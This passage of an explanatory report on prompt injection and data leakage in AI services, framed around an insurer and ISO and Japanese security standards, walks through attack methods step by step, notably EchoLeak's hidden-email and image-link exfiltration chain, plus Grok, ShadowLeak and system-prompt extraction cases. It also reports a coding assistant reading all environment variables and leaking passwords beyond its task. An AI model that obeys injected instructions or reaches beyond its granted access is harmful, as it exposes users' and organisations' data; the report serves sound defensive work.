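5. The software around the model displays the answer or carries out the request, using the legitimate user's rights.

Prompt injection can do harm without leaking any information. In one of the ministry's examples, someone hides an instruction in a web page telling any fact-checking AI to conclude that the page is true. A user who asks an assistant to check the page then receives false information as confirmed fact. The insurer could face the same problem with a forged repair invoice.

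An instruction saved in the service's memory can affect later conversations, even after someone has deleted the original document. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports four attacks on AI agents from a ten-day period in July, including one that used poisoned memory. All four exploited the same underlying flaw.

Prompt injection is more dangerous in agents because they act on what they read. David C suggests assuming that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use. The Japanese ministry left agents out of its guideline because the technology was changing too fast to settle which threats and countermeasures are specific to them. That is understandable, but it means providers in Japan who rely on the guideline get the least help with agents, the systems that can do the most damage.

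Attackers are now attempting prompt injection outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), published a month later, describes criminals developing tools for such attacks. The websites are proof of attempts, but not that any agent made a payment.

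### Five ways for information to leak

Prompt injection can cause leakage through outputs, but so can an incorrect access setting or an ordinary programming error. A user may see the same thing in each case, such as a stranger's address.

A service with retrieval-augmented generation can reveal the contents of documents that the user has no right to see. The search may run under its own account, with access to every file, and it selects passages that resemble the question. Unless the software also checks what the user is allowed to read, an employee who asks about pay scales may receive a summary of the directors' salaries. This can happen without any wrongdoing by the employee or malfunction in the search or the model. It can also happen when the service does check access rights, if somebody set them too loosely years ago. Few people would have come across the file before the assistant was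 introduced.

**Memorised training data.** A model can reproduce some passages from its training data word for word, particularly those that occurred many times. For the insurer, the main danger is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on the company's own documents. The communications ministry advises developers and providers to consider keeping confidential information out of this data. After training, nobody can delete a passage from the model like a file, because it is spread across the model's numerical parameters. The provider can filter the passage out of the answers or replace the model.

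It can also be hard to tell whether there was a leak. A model that writes a plausible name and address may have memorised them or made them up, and the insurer can find out which only by comparing the output with the training data, which the developer may not share.

Users regularly get models to repeat their system prompts, the standing instructions they operate under. On the day Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny posted a 953,659-character file that 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) describes as the complete system prompt and tool definitions from the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic had published a version of 31,881 characters the same day. Part of the difference is that about 330,000 characters of the longer file describe the interfaces of 128 tools.

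The harm from disclosing a system prompt depends on what it contains. An instruction to answer only questions about insurance is not very sensitive, but a password is, and the code name of an unreleased product, which is the ministry's example, might be. The ministry advises providers to keep credentials out of the prompt and store them separately. Providers would do well to write every system prompt as if customers will read it.

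**Data from another session.** Online services often store recent results temporarily so that they can respond faster. If a programming error causes a result to be stored under the wrong user, that user may receive an answer meant for someone else. This can happen even when the model is working normally. An online shop can have the same fault, and its programmers would look for it in the same places.

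**Links and tool calls.** An output can carry information out of the organisation even if nobody reads it. When a browser requests a web address that contains data, the server receives that data. A link or image in an answer can therefore leak information, and so can an agent that sends an e-mail or opens a web page.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data in this way: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The insurer's assistant has all three if it can read customer files, open claim forms and send e-mail. Each feature is reasonable on its own, and different people may have approved them.

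### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented case of prompt injection combined with leakage. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their e-mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives Aim Labs' own account, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack and its timeline. It went roughly like this:

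1. The attacker sent an employee an e-mail containing only text. The instructions read as if they were for the employee and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let them through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the e-mail along with internal documents. Aim Labs had made this more likely by covering many everyday office topics in one long message.
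3. Following the e-mail, the model picked out the most sensitive information in front of it and put it in the web address of an image in its answer.
4. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed some less common ways of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. It would not contact an unapproved site, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list. That service then contacted the attacker's server and delivered the information.

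The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the e-mail. The screen showed what looked like a broken image, and the answer did not cite the malicious e-mail because the e-mail contained an instruction not to mention it.

The attack could expose anything in the text that Copilot gave its model. According to Ravia, this included the conversation so far, preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation, and whatever Copilot had retrieved from e-mail, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. The attacker got only what the employee's question had brought up and the employee had the right to read, though this could still be very serious if the account belonged to an executive.

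Microsoft began fixing the vulnerability in the spring and finished in May 2025. The fix was on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published the vulnerability on 11 June, together with Aim Labs' disclosure. According to Ravia, Aim Labs knew of no setting that a customer's administrators could have used to prevent the attack.

No one has reported criminal use of EchoLeak. Microsoft told customers that none of them were affected, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the exploitation status as "none" as of 14 June 2025, three days after publication. This reassurance depends heavily on Microsoft, which ran both Copilot and the Teams service that passed the data on. A customer checking independently would have had little to look at beyond old e-mails.

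The database entry lists two severity scores for the flaw on the same ten-point scale, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft assumed that the effects spread beyond the vulnerable component and included a small loss of integrity, while the lower score is based on neither assumption. A company that calls out its incident team only for critical vulnerabilities would have had to decide which score to use.

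Opinions differ on how new the attack was. Ravia calls it the first practical attack on this kind of application that adversaries could weaponise, though Aim also sells protection against such attacks. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* describes it as an extended variant of an attack researchers had already found in a dozen products. Both can be right, because the combination of private data, hostile text and a web address was familiar, but an attack that needed no click and got past several of Microsoft's defences was a considerable advance.

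For incident handling, it matters more that Microsoft's fix applied only to a particular route. The company could repair a link filter and close off a Teams service, but it could not make the model reliably separate the e-mail from the employee's question.

### Two cases from 2026

In another Copilot case, in August 2026, hidden input led the assistant to send out a password. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentions the case while reporting a similar attack against Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company.

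Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, showed that instructions in a web page could make Grok send a user's chats and other personal information to an outside address. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page. Utevsky had disguised the instructions so that filters scanning text before it reached the model did not recognise them. Grok's operator learned of the flaw in June, but Grok was still leaking data when the report appeared two months later.

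Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, so two months is not exceptional. But unlike EchoLeak, the Grok flaw became public before there was a fix. An organisation whose staff used Grok in August therefore knew about a flaw it could not fix, and had to decide whether to stop using the service or the feature.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a case from November that involved no attacker. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file. It instead read all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share, often including credentials) and leaked live passwords. The assistant had read entire configuration files in ten separate sessions.

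Both the instruction to review the code and the assistant's access to the computer were legitimate, so better resistance to injection would have made no difference here. The incident happened because the assistant could read far more than the task required. That excess access also makes a successful injection damaging.

### How often injection succeeds

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection attacks, and these rates have fallen. However, they depend so much on test design that a single percentage means very little.

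VentureBeat reports prompt injection results from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. A system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

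| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
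| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security company that tests models from many developers. The browser result comes from Anthropic's own system card and applies to Opus 5 in Anthropic's software, so another company's browser agent built on the same model might do worse.

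If each attempt against Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 98% of attacks would succeed within 20 attempts. The actual figure was only 78.6% after 200. Some situations must therefore be much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who fails repeatedly at one may do better to move to another.

Even if the 129 browser scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers are not a random sample, because they look for whatever the test left out. The result is still a large improvement on the attack success rates against models only a few months earlier.

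Comparisons between developers are harder to find. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard for a benchmark called LivePI, lists these rates from May 2026:

- Claude Opus 4.6: 10.7%
- Kimi K2.5: 16.6%
- GPT-5.3-Codex: 27.2%
- GLM-5: 27.8%
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 29.6%

The leaderboard omits the number of attempts each model faced, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages. Opus 4.6 has the best score on the leaderboard, but its rate in the other tests ranges from 0% to 78.6%. A customer comparing two services should ask which interface the developer tested, how many attempts the attackers had, and whether the test used the same safeguards the customer will have.

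A newer model is not always better at resisting prompt injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, and criticised the company for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, called it the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection. An incident team therefore can't assume that an upgrade has reduced the risk, and should record the date of every model change.

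The evaluations are not entirely independent of the developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public competition in indirect injection against AI agents, and the paper's authors come from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for testing AI. This cooperation gives the testers access and expertise, but it also means that the companies under test help write up the results.

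Anthropic has since released newer models, including Fable 5.2 in November, so the percentages above are for models that many customers will already have replaced. They are best read as evidence of how widely the results vary.

### Whether injection can be eliminated

Writing for the NCSC, David C says "there's a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and that organisations should aim to make attacks less likely and less harmful. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Japan's communications ministry considers it difficult to remove the causes completely, given the nature of AI.

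The results for Opus 5 are the best evidence for the opposing view. Developers have greatly reduced the success rate of attacks without finding an equivalent of the parameterised query. If the rate keeps falling, injection might become so rare and difficult that the lack of a guarantee hardly matters. People accept many security measures that work only most of the time, such as spam filters.

The disagreement is partly about what would count as a solution. A spam filter that misses one message in a hundred is still good, because most spam does little harm, but a model that follows one malicious e-mail in a hundred may give away the company's merger plans, and the attacker can send a thousand e-mails for almost nothing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* makes a similar point about an earlier Anthropic result, in which an attacker who adapted and combined known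 techniques succeeded 1% of the time. It calls that rate a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

Present evidence suggests that no defence can guarantee to stop prompt injection, although attack success rates can fall much further. An organisation can already limit the harm by designing the service so that a model can do little damage if it follows the wrong instruction.

The simplest way to do this is probably to remove at least one of Willison's three capabilities. If an assistant reads customer files and strangers' claim forms but has no way to contact the outside, it cannot send the files out. Blocking outside contact takes more than switching off e-mail. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image that the browser loaded automatically.

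Under a more flexible rule, which David C takes from a discussion between Willison and the programmer Baibhav Bista, a model should have no more rights than the party whose text it is processing. While the insurer's assistant reads a claim form, it would have the rights of a member of the public, so it could not look up other customers or send e-mail on the insurer's behalf. Ordinary software has to enforce this limit, because injected text that could override the model's other instructions could override this one too. Microsoft has developed an approach called FIDES, which controls how information may flow through an agent. According to PYMNTS, it is meant to prevent indirect injection by fixed rules rather than by probability.

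These designs limit what an assistant can do. Reddy and Gujral note that keeping outside e-mails away from Copilot would restore a security boundary but could also make it miss relevant information. An insurer would have little use for an assistant that could not use a customer's claim form to look up that customer's policy. Somebody therefore has to define exceptions, and an attacker can target each one.

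Limits on the assistant's tools protect mainly against theft and unauthorised actions. Text in a claim form can still cause the assistant to describe a suspicious claim as routine, which requires no outside connection or special rights. The harm occurs when a person trusts that answer, so limits on tools cannot replace human checks on important decisions.

### What this breaks in conventional incident handling

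With prompt injection and leakage through outputs, incident teams often find fewer than in conventional incidents of the four things they usually expect: a vulnerability they can patch, an intruder they can identify, a fault they can reproduce, and a log entry that shows the breach. Few conventional incidents have all four, but most have enough for a team to start with.

| Failure | Vulnerability to patch | Intruder to identify | Reproducible fault | Log entry showing the breach |
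|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | In part | Usually the person typing | Not reliably | Yes, if logs keep whole conversations |
| Indirect injection | In part | Seldom | Not reliably | Only if logs keep the retrieved text |
| Documents beyond the user's rights | Yes, the access settings | None | Usually | Looks like normal use |
| Memorised training data | No | Often none | Sometimes | In the output only |
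| Disclosed system prompt | In part | Sometimes, if the person publishes it | Often | Yes, if logs keep whole conversations |
| Data from another session | Yes, the software | None | Hard if it depends on timing | Probably at the provider |
| Data sent by link or tool call | The route, but not the model | Perhaps a server address | Not reliably | Sometimes only at the provider |

To patch conventional software, a team reads an advisory, checks which of its machines run the affected version, and updates them. The EchoLeak entry describes a hosted service and gives no version number. Microsoft had already changed the service when the entry appeared, so customers only had to find out whether anyone had exploited the flaw before then. Attackers can also look for another route to the same model, as the Copilot case of August 2026 suggests.

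An attacker using indirect injection never logs in. The insurer's access records would show a claims handler's AI assistant opening files that the handler is entitled to open. A search for a stolen password or an unfamiliar computer would find nothing, and might lead the team to suspect the handler. The team may be able to trace the person who wrote the hidden text through the e-mail or the website, but only after identifying the document that contained it. In four of the seven rows, there may be no intruder if the person who obtained the system prompt was merely curious.

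As Willison points out, models do not respond in exactly the same way every time. The answer also depends on the model version, the memory and the documents that the search returned that day. Failing to reproduce an injection is therefore weak evidence that it did not happen. If an injection works on 5% of attempts, an investigator who repeats it 20 times under identical conditions has a 36% chance of never seeing it succeed, and might then close the case as a false alarm.

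*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. A crafted e-mail made the agent find sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside address. The attack worked every time in the researchers' controlled tests. Because the agent ran on the provider's servers, the outgoing request might never appear in the logs of the user's browser or the company's own computers, so even an organisation that keeps good logs could miss the leak.

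The team needs a record of which files the assistant opened and where it sent their contents, even if the assistant has produced an explanation of the incident. In Udinmwen's case, the coding assistant produced an admission that it had leaked passwords. Such an admission can be a useful lead, but a model generates an explanation of its past behaviour in the same way as any other text, and the explanation can be wrong.

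## Choosing controls and judging what a certificate shows

The insurer can prevent some of these failures and limit the damage from others. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose controls that fit them and document the choice, rather than apply a fixed set of measures. The controls chosen therefore depend on whether the organisation identified the AI service's risks.

### From one risk to a list of controls

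Suppose the insurer plans a support assistant for its website. Customers will log in and ask about their policies, and the assistant will search the customer files for answers. One obvious risk is that a customer obtains somebody else's data. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the insurer would deal with it roughly like this:

1. **Set the criteria.** Management decides how to score risks and which scores it will accept. The standard prescribes no scale. Here the insurer scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 4, multiplies them, and accepts anything up to 4.
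2. **Describe the risk and name its owner.** The owner is someone with the authority to accept or refuse the risk, such as the head of customer service.
3. **Analyse it.** In the first design, the search runs under a single account that can open all 200,000 customer files. The insurer scores likelihood at 3 and consequence at 4, which makes 12.
4. **Choose a treatment.** The usual options are to avoid the risk (the assistant reads no files), reduce it, share it with someone else, or accept it. The insurer decides to reduce it.
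5. **Determine the controls.** They can come from any source, including the insurer's own engineers.
6. **Compare them with Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001.** The annex lists 93 controls, and the comparison is a check that the insurer has not overlooked a necessary one.
7. **Write the statement of applicability and a treatment plan.** The plan sets out who will do what by when.
8. **Score what remains.** The owner approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk, or sends the design back.

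The scores help compare two possible controls. A filter that looks for injected instructions might reduce the likelihood from 3 to 2, for a score of 8, which is still too high. If the search can instead open only the logged-in customer's files, an injected instruction cannot make it retrieve anyone else's. Some routes remain, such as a stored answer shown to the wrong person, but they would usually expose one customer rather than 200,000. With likelihood and consequence both at 2, the score is 4, and the owner can accept the risk.

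The likelihood scores are guesses, because measured success rates for injection vary so much with the test that nobody can say with confidence whether a filter should score 2 or 3. Establishing how many files the assistant can open is much easier. For AI services, this is a good reason to prefer controls that limit the consequences.

The statement of applicability lists the controls the organisation considers necessary, why it needs them and whether they are in place. It also has to justify leaving out any control in Annex A. An extract for the support assistant might look like this:

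| Control | Included? | Reason | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 Information access restriction | Yes | The assistant searches customer files | In place |
| 8.12 Data leakage prevention | Yes | Answers can contain personal data | Partly in place: the filter finds only policy numbers |
| 8.28 Secure coding | Yes | The insurer's own code connects the model to the files | In place |
| 8.30 Outsourced development | No | The insurer's own staff write this code | Not applicable |
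| Own control: injection tests before each model change | Yes | Control 8.29, on security testing, is too general | Planned for March |

The excluded controls deserve as much attention as the included ones. A company that buys its model might exclude secure coding because it "does not develop software", even though an error in the few hundred lines of code that connect the model to the company's files can expose all of those files.

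ISO/IEC 27001 requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever a significant change is proposed or occurs. Letting the assistant send e-mail is such a change, even if an administrator can enable it in a minute.

Ministries also have a short form for sorting AI projects by risk, which is an annex to DS-920. It has three questions:

- Could errors in the output have serious effects on people's rights, safety or property, or on a company's business?
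- Do members of the public use the system, or only people who can judge its output?
- Does a person judge the output before anyone acts on it?

A system that automatically answers e-mails counts as high risk if no official checks the replies, even when the work is minor and only one ministry uses the system.

The form is quick to fill in, but none of its questions covers what the system can read. An internal assistant with access to every personnel file could be rated low risk if its work is routine and staff check its answers. DS-920 partly makes up for this with a footnote instructing ministries to consult their chief information security officer where security is relevant. A company that borrows the form should add a fourth question about access to data.

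### What the existing controls can and cannot do

AI does not appear in any of the 93 control titles in JSA's Japanese text of ISO/IEC 27002. The controls on leakage prevention, secure coding and cloud services were new in the 2022 international edition, which was published nine months before ChatGPT was released. Many of them are still useful for AI services, but each has limits.

#### Access restriction (8.3)

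Access control is probably the most valuable of the existing controls, because ordinary software can enforce it outside the model. The software checks the user's rights before it passes any document to the model, so an attacker cannot word a request that makes the model reveal a file it never received. The communications ministry's guideline recommends setting rights to the document store by user or role, and giving the orchestrator, the software that connects the model to other systems, only the rights it needs.

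The control fails if the permissions are wrong to begin with. It can also fail if the service searches a copy of the documents. When an employee moves to another department, they may lose access to the original files immediately, while the copy keeps the old permissions until its next update.

Access restriction also does little against indirect injection that uses the victim's own access rights, as in EchoLeak. It does not work inside a model either. If the insurer fine-tunes a model on claims files, it cannot restrict what the model learned from a particular file to certain users.

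#### Data leakage prevention (8.12)

A typical filter searches outgoing text for patterns. If the insurer's policy numbers consist of two letters and eight digits, the filter can block any answer that contains such a number. This catches careless disclosure with little effort, but a model can express the same information in other ways, such as writing the digits as words, translating them, or spreading them over three answers. It can also write "the baker on Station Road who claimed for depression treatment last spring", which identifies a person without matching any pattern.

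A second model can check the meaning of an answer instead of its form. It will catch some paraphrases, but it makes mistakes of its own, and hostile text in the answer may influence it too. It can also block many harmless answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a leak, and the checking model blocks 90% of leaks and 1% of harmless answers. In a million answers, it would block 90 of the 100 leaks and 9,999 harmless answers, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked answers would contain a leak. Staff who review the blocked answers will soon stop expecting to find leaks.

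Restricting where data can be sent is often more reliable than inspecting its content, because a blocked address stays blocked however the model words the message. The weak point is the list of approved addresses. In the EchoLeak attack, data left through an approved Microsoft service.

#### Secure coding (8.28)

For an AI service, the main rule is to treat the model's output as untrusted input. The software around the model should not run a database command just because the model wrote it, and should not load images from addresses in an answer. Before giving the model customer 4711's file, the software should check that customer 4711 is the one logged in.

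Secure coding can block the ways a bad output causes damage, and it is the main defence against mixing up two users' sessions. It cannot fix the model itself, and a carefully worded system prompt does not replace secure coding.

#### Suppliers and cloud services (5.19 to 5.23)

These five controls cover relationships with suppliers, agreements with them, the supply chain behind them, changes to their services, and the use of cloud services. They give the insurer a reason to find out which company built the model, where it runs, and who can read the conversations. Control 5.21, on the supply chain, is also the natural place to address a threat the communications ministry describes, in which an attacker publishes a doctored model and waits for someone to build it into a service.

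The insurer may have no contract with the developer and little power to change the provider's standard terms. Model updates are particularly difficult to handle because a new version may answer thousands of questions differently, and even the developer cannot list all the differences, as is usually done for ordinary software. DS-920 therefore requires ministries to check quality, bias, security and cost before they offer users a major model update, taking the system's purpose and the expense into account.

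Other controls in the catalogue help with particular failures:

| Failure | Useful controls | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 8.3 access restriction, 8.28 secure coding, 8.29 security testing | The model can still misuse the rights it has |
| Documents beyond the user's rights | 8.3 access restriction, 5.18 access rights | Old files that are open to everyone |
| Memorised training data | 8.11 data masking, before training | Passages that nobody thought to mask |
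| Disclosed system prompt | 5.17 authentication information, by keeping passwords out | The instructions themselves |
| Data from another session | 8.28 secure coding, 8.29 security testing | Errors that appear only under heavy load |
| Data sent by link or tool call | 8.23 web filtering, 8.12 leakage prevention | Approved sites that pass data on |
| Secrets pasted into a public chatbot | 5.10 acceptable use, 5.23 cloud services | Staff who use their own phones |
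| Overloaded service | 8.6 capacity management | A few requests that are very expensive to answer |

### ISO/IEC 27090 and the attacks it names

The ISO/IEC 27000 family now covers prompt injection and other attacks on AI systems in ISO/IEC 27090:2026, which was published on 14 October 2026 according to a catalogue entry from Serbia's national standards body (ISS, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026*, 2026). The standard is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems. It explains the consequences of AI-specific security threats, and how to detect and mitigate them, throughout a system's life.

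IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) describes the standard's contents. Clause 5 covers applying information security to AI, clause 6 the types of compromise, and clause 7 mitigations and how they interact. The interactions matter because one measure can undermine another. For example, complete logs help trace an injection but also give an attacker more to steal. One annex maps the attacks to stages in a system's life and to the assets at risk. The others deal with AI versions of conventional attacks and with federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data.

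The standard treats at least a dozen attacks, with about a page on each. They include:

- **poisoning**, which corrupts the training data or the model
- **evasion**, which misleads a model with carefully crafted input
- **membership inference**, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data
- **model inversion**, which reconstructs training data from a model's behaviour
- **model stealing**, which copies the model or takes the data behind it
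- **prompt injection**
- **output injection**, a term that usually means getting a model to write something harmful to the software that receives its output, such as a database command.

ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so no organisation can obtain a certificate for following it. *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post on IsecT's site, shows that the final draft still had "guidance" in its title. But the published title begins "Addressing security threats", so a buyer could wrongly think that the standard sets requirements.

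The practical way to use ISO/IEC 27090 is through the statement of applicability. If the insurer adopts a measure from the standard as a control, an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor can check whether the insurer has put it in place. An auditor cannot fail a company merely for ignoring ISO/IEC 27090, but a company whose risk assessment leaves out prompt injection will find the omission harder to defend now that a standard in the same family describes the attack.

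IsecT mainly criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries. The standard largely leaves out insiders at the organisations that develop or use the AI, and accidents such as design flaws and bugs. IsecT also notes that the standard covers threats to the system's owner rather than to users or third parties, and excludes attacks by AI systems on other AI systems.

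Several of the failures described so far fall outside its focus because they did not involve an attack. These include the coding assistant that leaked live passwords in November 2026, the employee who pasted a merger plan into a chatbot, and the access setting that somebody left too loose years ago.

ISO/IEC 27090 need not repeat the guidance on loose access settings and careless employees already in ISO/IEC 27002, and ISO's summary of ISO/IEC 27090 stresses that established security practices remain essential. The two standards are less suited to an AI agent that goes beyond its task without any attacker involved. The controls in ISO/IEC 27002 can limit the agent's rights, but they were not written for software that finds its own way around obstacles, and ISO/IEC 27090 deals mainly with adversaries. An organisation that uses agents therefore has to add this risk to its assessment itself.

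### The privacy standard that is still to come

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27091, will cover privacy in AI systems, but it had not been published by mid-October 2026. ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091* (2026) still listed it then as a final draft, registered for formal approval on 13 July. National bodies vote on the text at that stage, and large changes are unlikely.

IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27091* (2025) describes an earlier draft, which sets out how to analyse privacy risks, discusses threats to models, and explains how to build privacy into a system from the start. The threats include extraction of training data and insiders, who are not the main focus of ISO/IEC 27090. Suggested controls include limiting access, replacing names with pseudonyms, and filtering inputs and outputs.

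The draft largely omitted incident handling and referred to ISO/IEC 27090 for it. If the final text does the same, neither standard will cover accidental leaks of personal data through an AI service well, since ISO/IEC 27090 concentrates on attacks. IsecT also found too little about people who withdraw consent after a developer has trained a model on their data. The insurer would face this problem if it fine-tuned a model on claims files and a former customer asked it to delete everything.

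### ISO/IEC 42001 and the communications ministry's guideline

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it has a risk assessment, a statement of applicability and an annex of controls, and organisations can be certified against it. But it covers more than security. An organisation has to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and the controls address data quality, information for users and the communication of incidents.

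ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore the better fit for many of DS-920's risk cases. An ISMS may not cover the assistant's biased advice on claims from people with foreign names, whereas an organization with an AI management system should have identified the possibility beforehand and made somebody responsible for it. However, ISO/IEC 42001 does not explain how an engineer can stop a hidden instruction in a claim form.

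The communications ministry's guideline of March 2026 has more of this technical detail. It sorts the main measures by who can take them:

| Measure | Who takes it | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to resist improper instructions | Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Put restrictions in the system prompt | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check what users type | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
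| Check retrieved text | Provider | | Yes | |
| Check the output | Provider | Yes | Yes | |
| Limit the rights of the orchestrator and document search | Provider | Yes | Yes | |

An empty cell doesn't mean that no measure exists. The guideline advises combining several measures because one alone may not be enough. It also recommends red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. For this, developers can use Japanese test data from the National Institute of Informatics, which collected about 58,000 entries, including 8,911 successful attacks, through an online game called Ailbreak.

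An attacker can overload an AI service by sending a prompt that needs an enormous amount of computation, or by making the model keep calling tools until the provider faces a large bill. An attacker can also use up the provider's quota with the developer, which stops the service for everyone. Providers usually limit requests to prevent this, but a limit based only on the number of requests will miss a few that each use a lot of computation or money.

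The ministry works through two examples, an internal chatbot that searches an organisation's documents and a public chatbot that uses only information from the open internet. It lists limits on the rights of the orchestrator and document search among the main measures for the internal chatbot but not for the public one, which is reasonable if everything the public chatbot can retrieve is public.

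The insurer's support assistant has outside users, like the public chatbot, and confidential files, like the internal one, so the insurer needs the measures from both examples. An engineer who followed only the public example would omit the most important control. The insurer should also expect more attacks than an internal service would receive.

Following the guideline can also help a company keep legal protection for its trade secrets after a leak. Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects data as a trade secret only if it is useful, not publicly known, and managed as a secret. In the ministry's view, data leaked from an AI system can still meet the last condition if the system had the recommended measures and the owner managed the data properly.

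The documents compare as follows:

| Document | What it adds for an AI service | Certificate available? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A process for assessing risks and choosing controls | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27002 | General controls, with guidance | No |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Attacks on AI, with ways to detect and mitigate them | No |
| ISO/IEC 27091 (final draft) | Privacy risks in AI systems and models | No |
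| ISO/IEC 42001 | Effects on people and society, and responsibility for AI | Yes |
| The communications ministry's guideline | Technical measures for language models, sorted by role | No |

There is therefore no certificate for the documents that cover prompt injection in the most detail. A buyer who looks only at certificates will learn a lot about how a provider manages risk but very little about how its assistant reacts to a hostile e-mail.

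### What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an independent body audited an organisation's ISMS and found that it met the standard's requirements. A certified provider should therefore have an incident procedure, a list of its risks and managers who review them. The certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

It is not evidence that a particular AI service is secure, for several reasons:

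- **Scope.** The organisation chooses which part of its business the ISMS covers. A certificate for "operation of the Tokyo data centre" does not cover an assistant that a product team in Osaka builds and runs.
- **Timing.** Auditors may have finished their work before the provider launched the assistant or gave it access to e-mail.
- **Sampling.** Auditors examine a selection of records and controls. They do not normally try to make the assistant reveal a customer's file.
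- **Accepted risks.** The provider decides which risks are tolerable, by its own criteria. It can correctly document that it accepts a risk its customers would never accept, and still keep its certificate.

The scope is on the certificate, but the risks the provider has accepted are in its internal documents. A customer should at least ask for the statement of applicability, or a summary if the provider treats the full version as confidential. If the statement contains nothing specific to AI, the provider may have covered AI risks under general controls, or may not have considered them. The customer can find out by asking which control deals with prompt injection.

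An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has similar limits. It covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a model is accurate, fair or hard to manipulate.

### What an ISMAP listing shows

Japan's government has its own assessment scheme for cloud services, the Information system Security Management and Assessment Program (ISMAP). A provider declares which services the assessment covers, has a registered auditor examine them, and applies for a place on a public list. Ministries that buy a cloud service to handle confidential information must in principle choose from the ISMAP lists.

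DS-920 requires its AI-specific measures even when a ministry picks a listed service. The ministry still has to assess the project's risks, work through the procurement checklist and prepare for risk cases.

A footnote in DS-920 covers cloud companies that offer other developers' models on their own AI platforms. DS-920 normally treats the data these models handle as meeting ISMAP's security requirements if the company has included the platform in its declared scope and the platform applies its security functions to the data. The individual models need not be in the declared scope or on the ISMAP list.

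Suppose a ministry uses such a platform and chooses one of its twenty models. The listing is evidence about how the platform stores data, who can access it and how the company runs its machines, but not about whether that model will follow an instruction hidden in a citizen's letter. The ministry could switch to a model that is much easier to manipulate, and the listing would not change.

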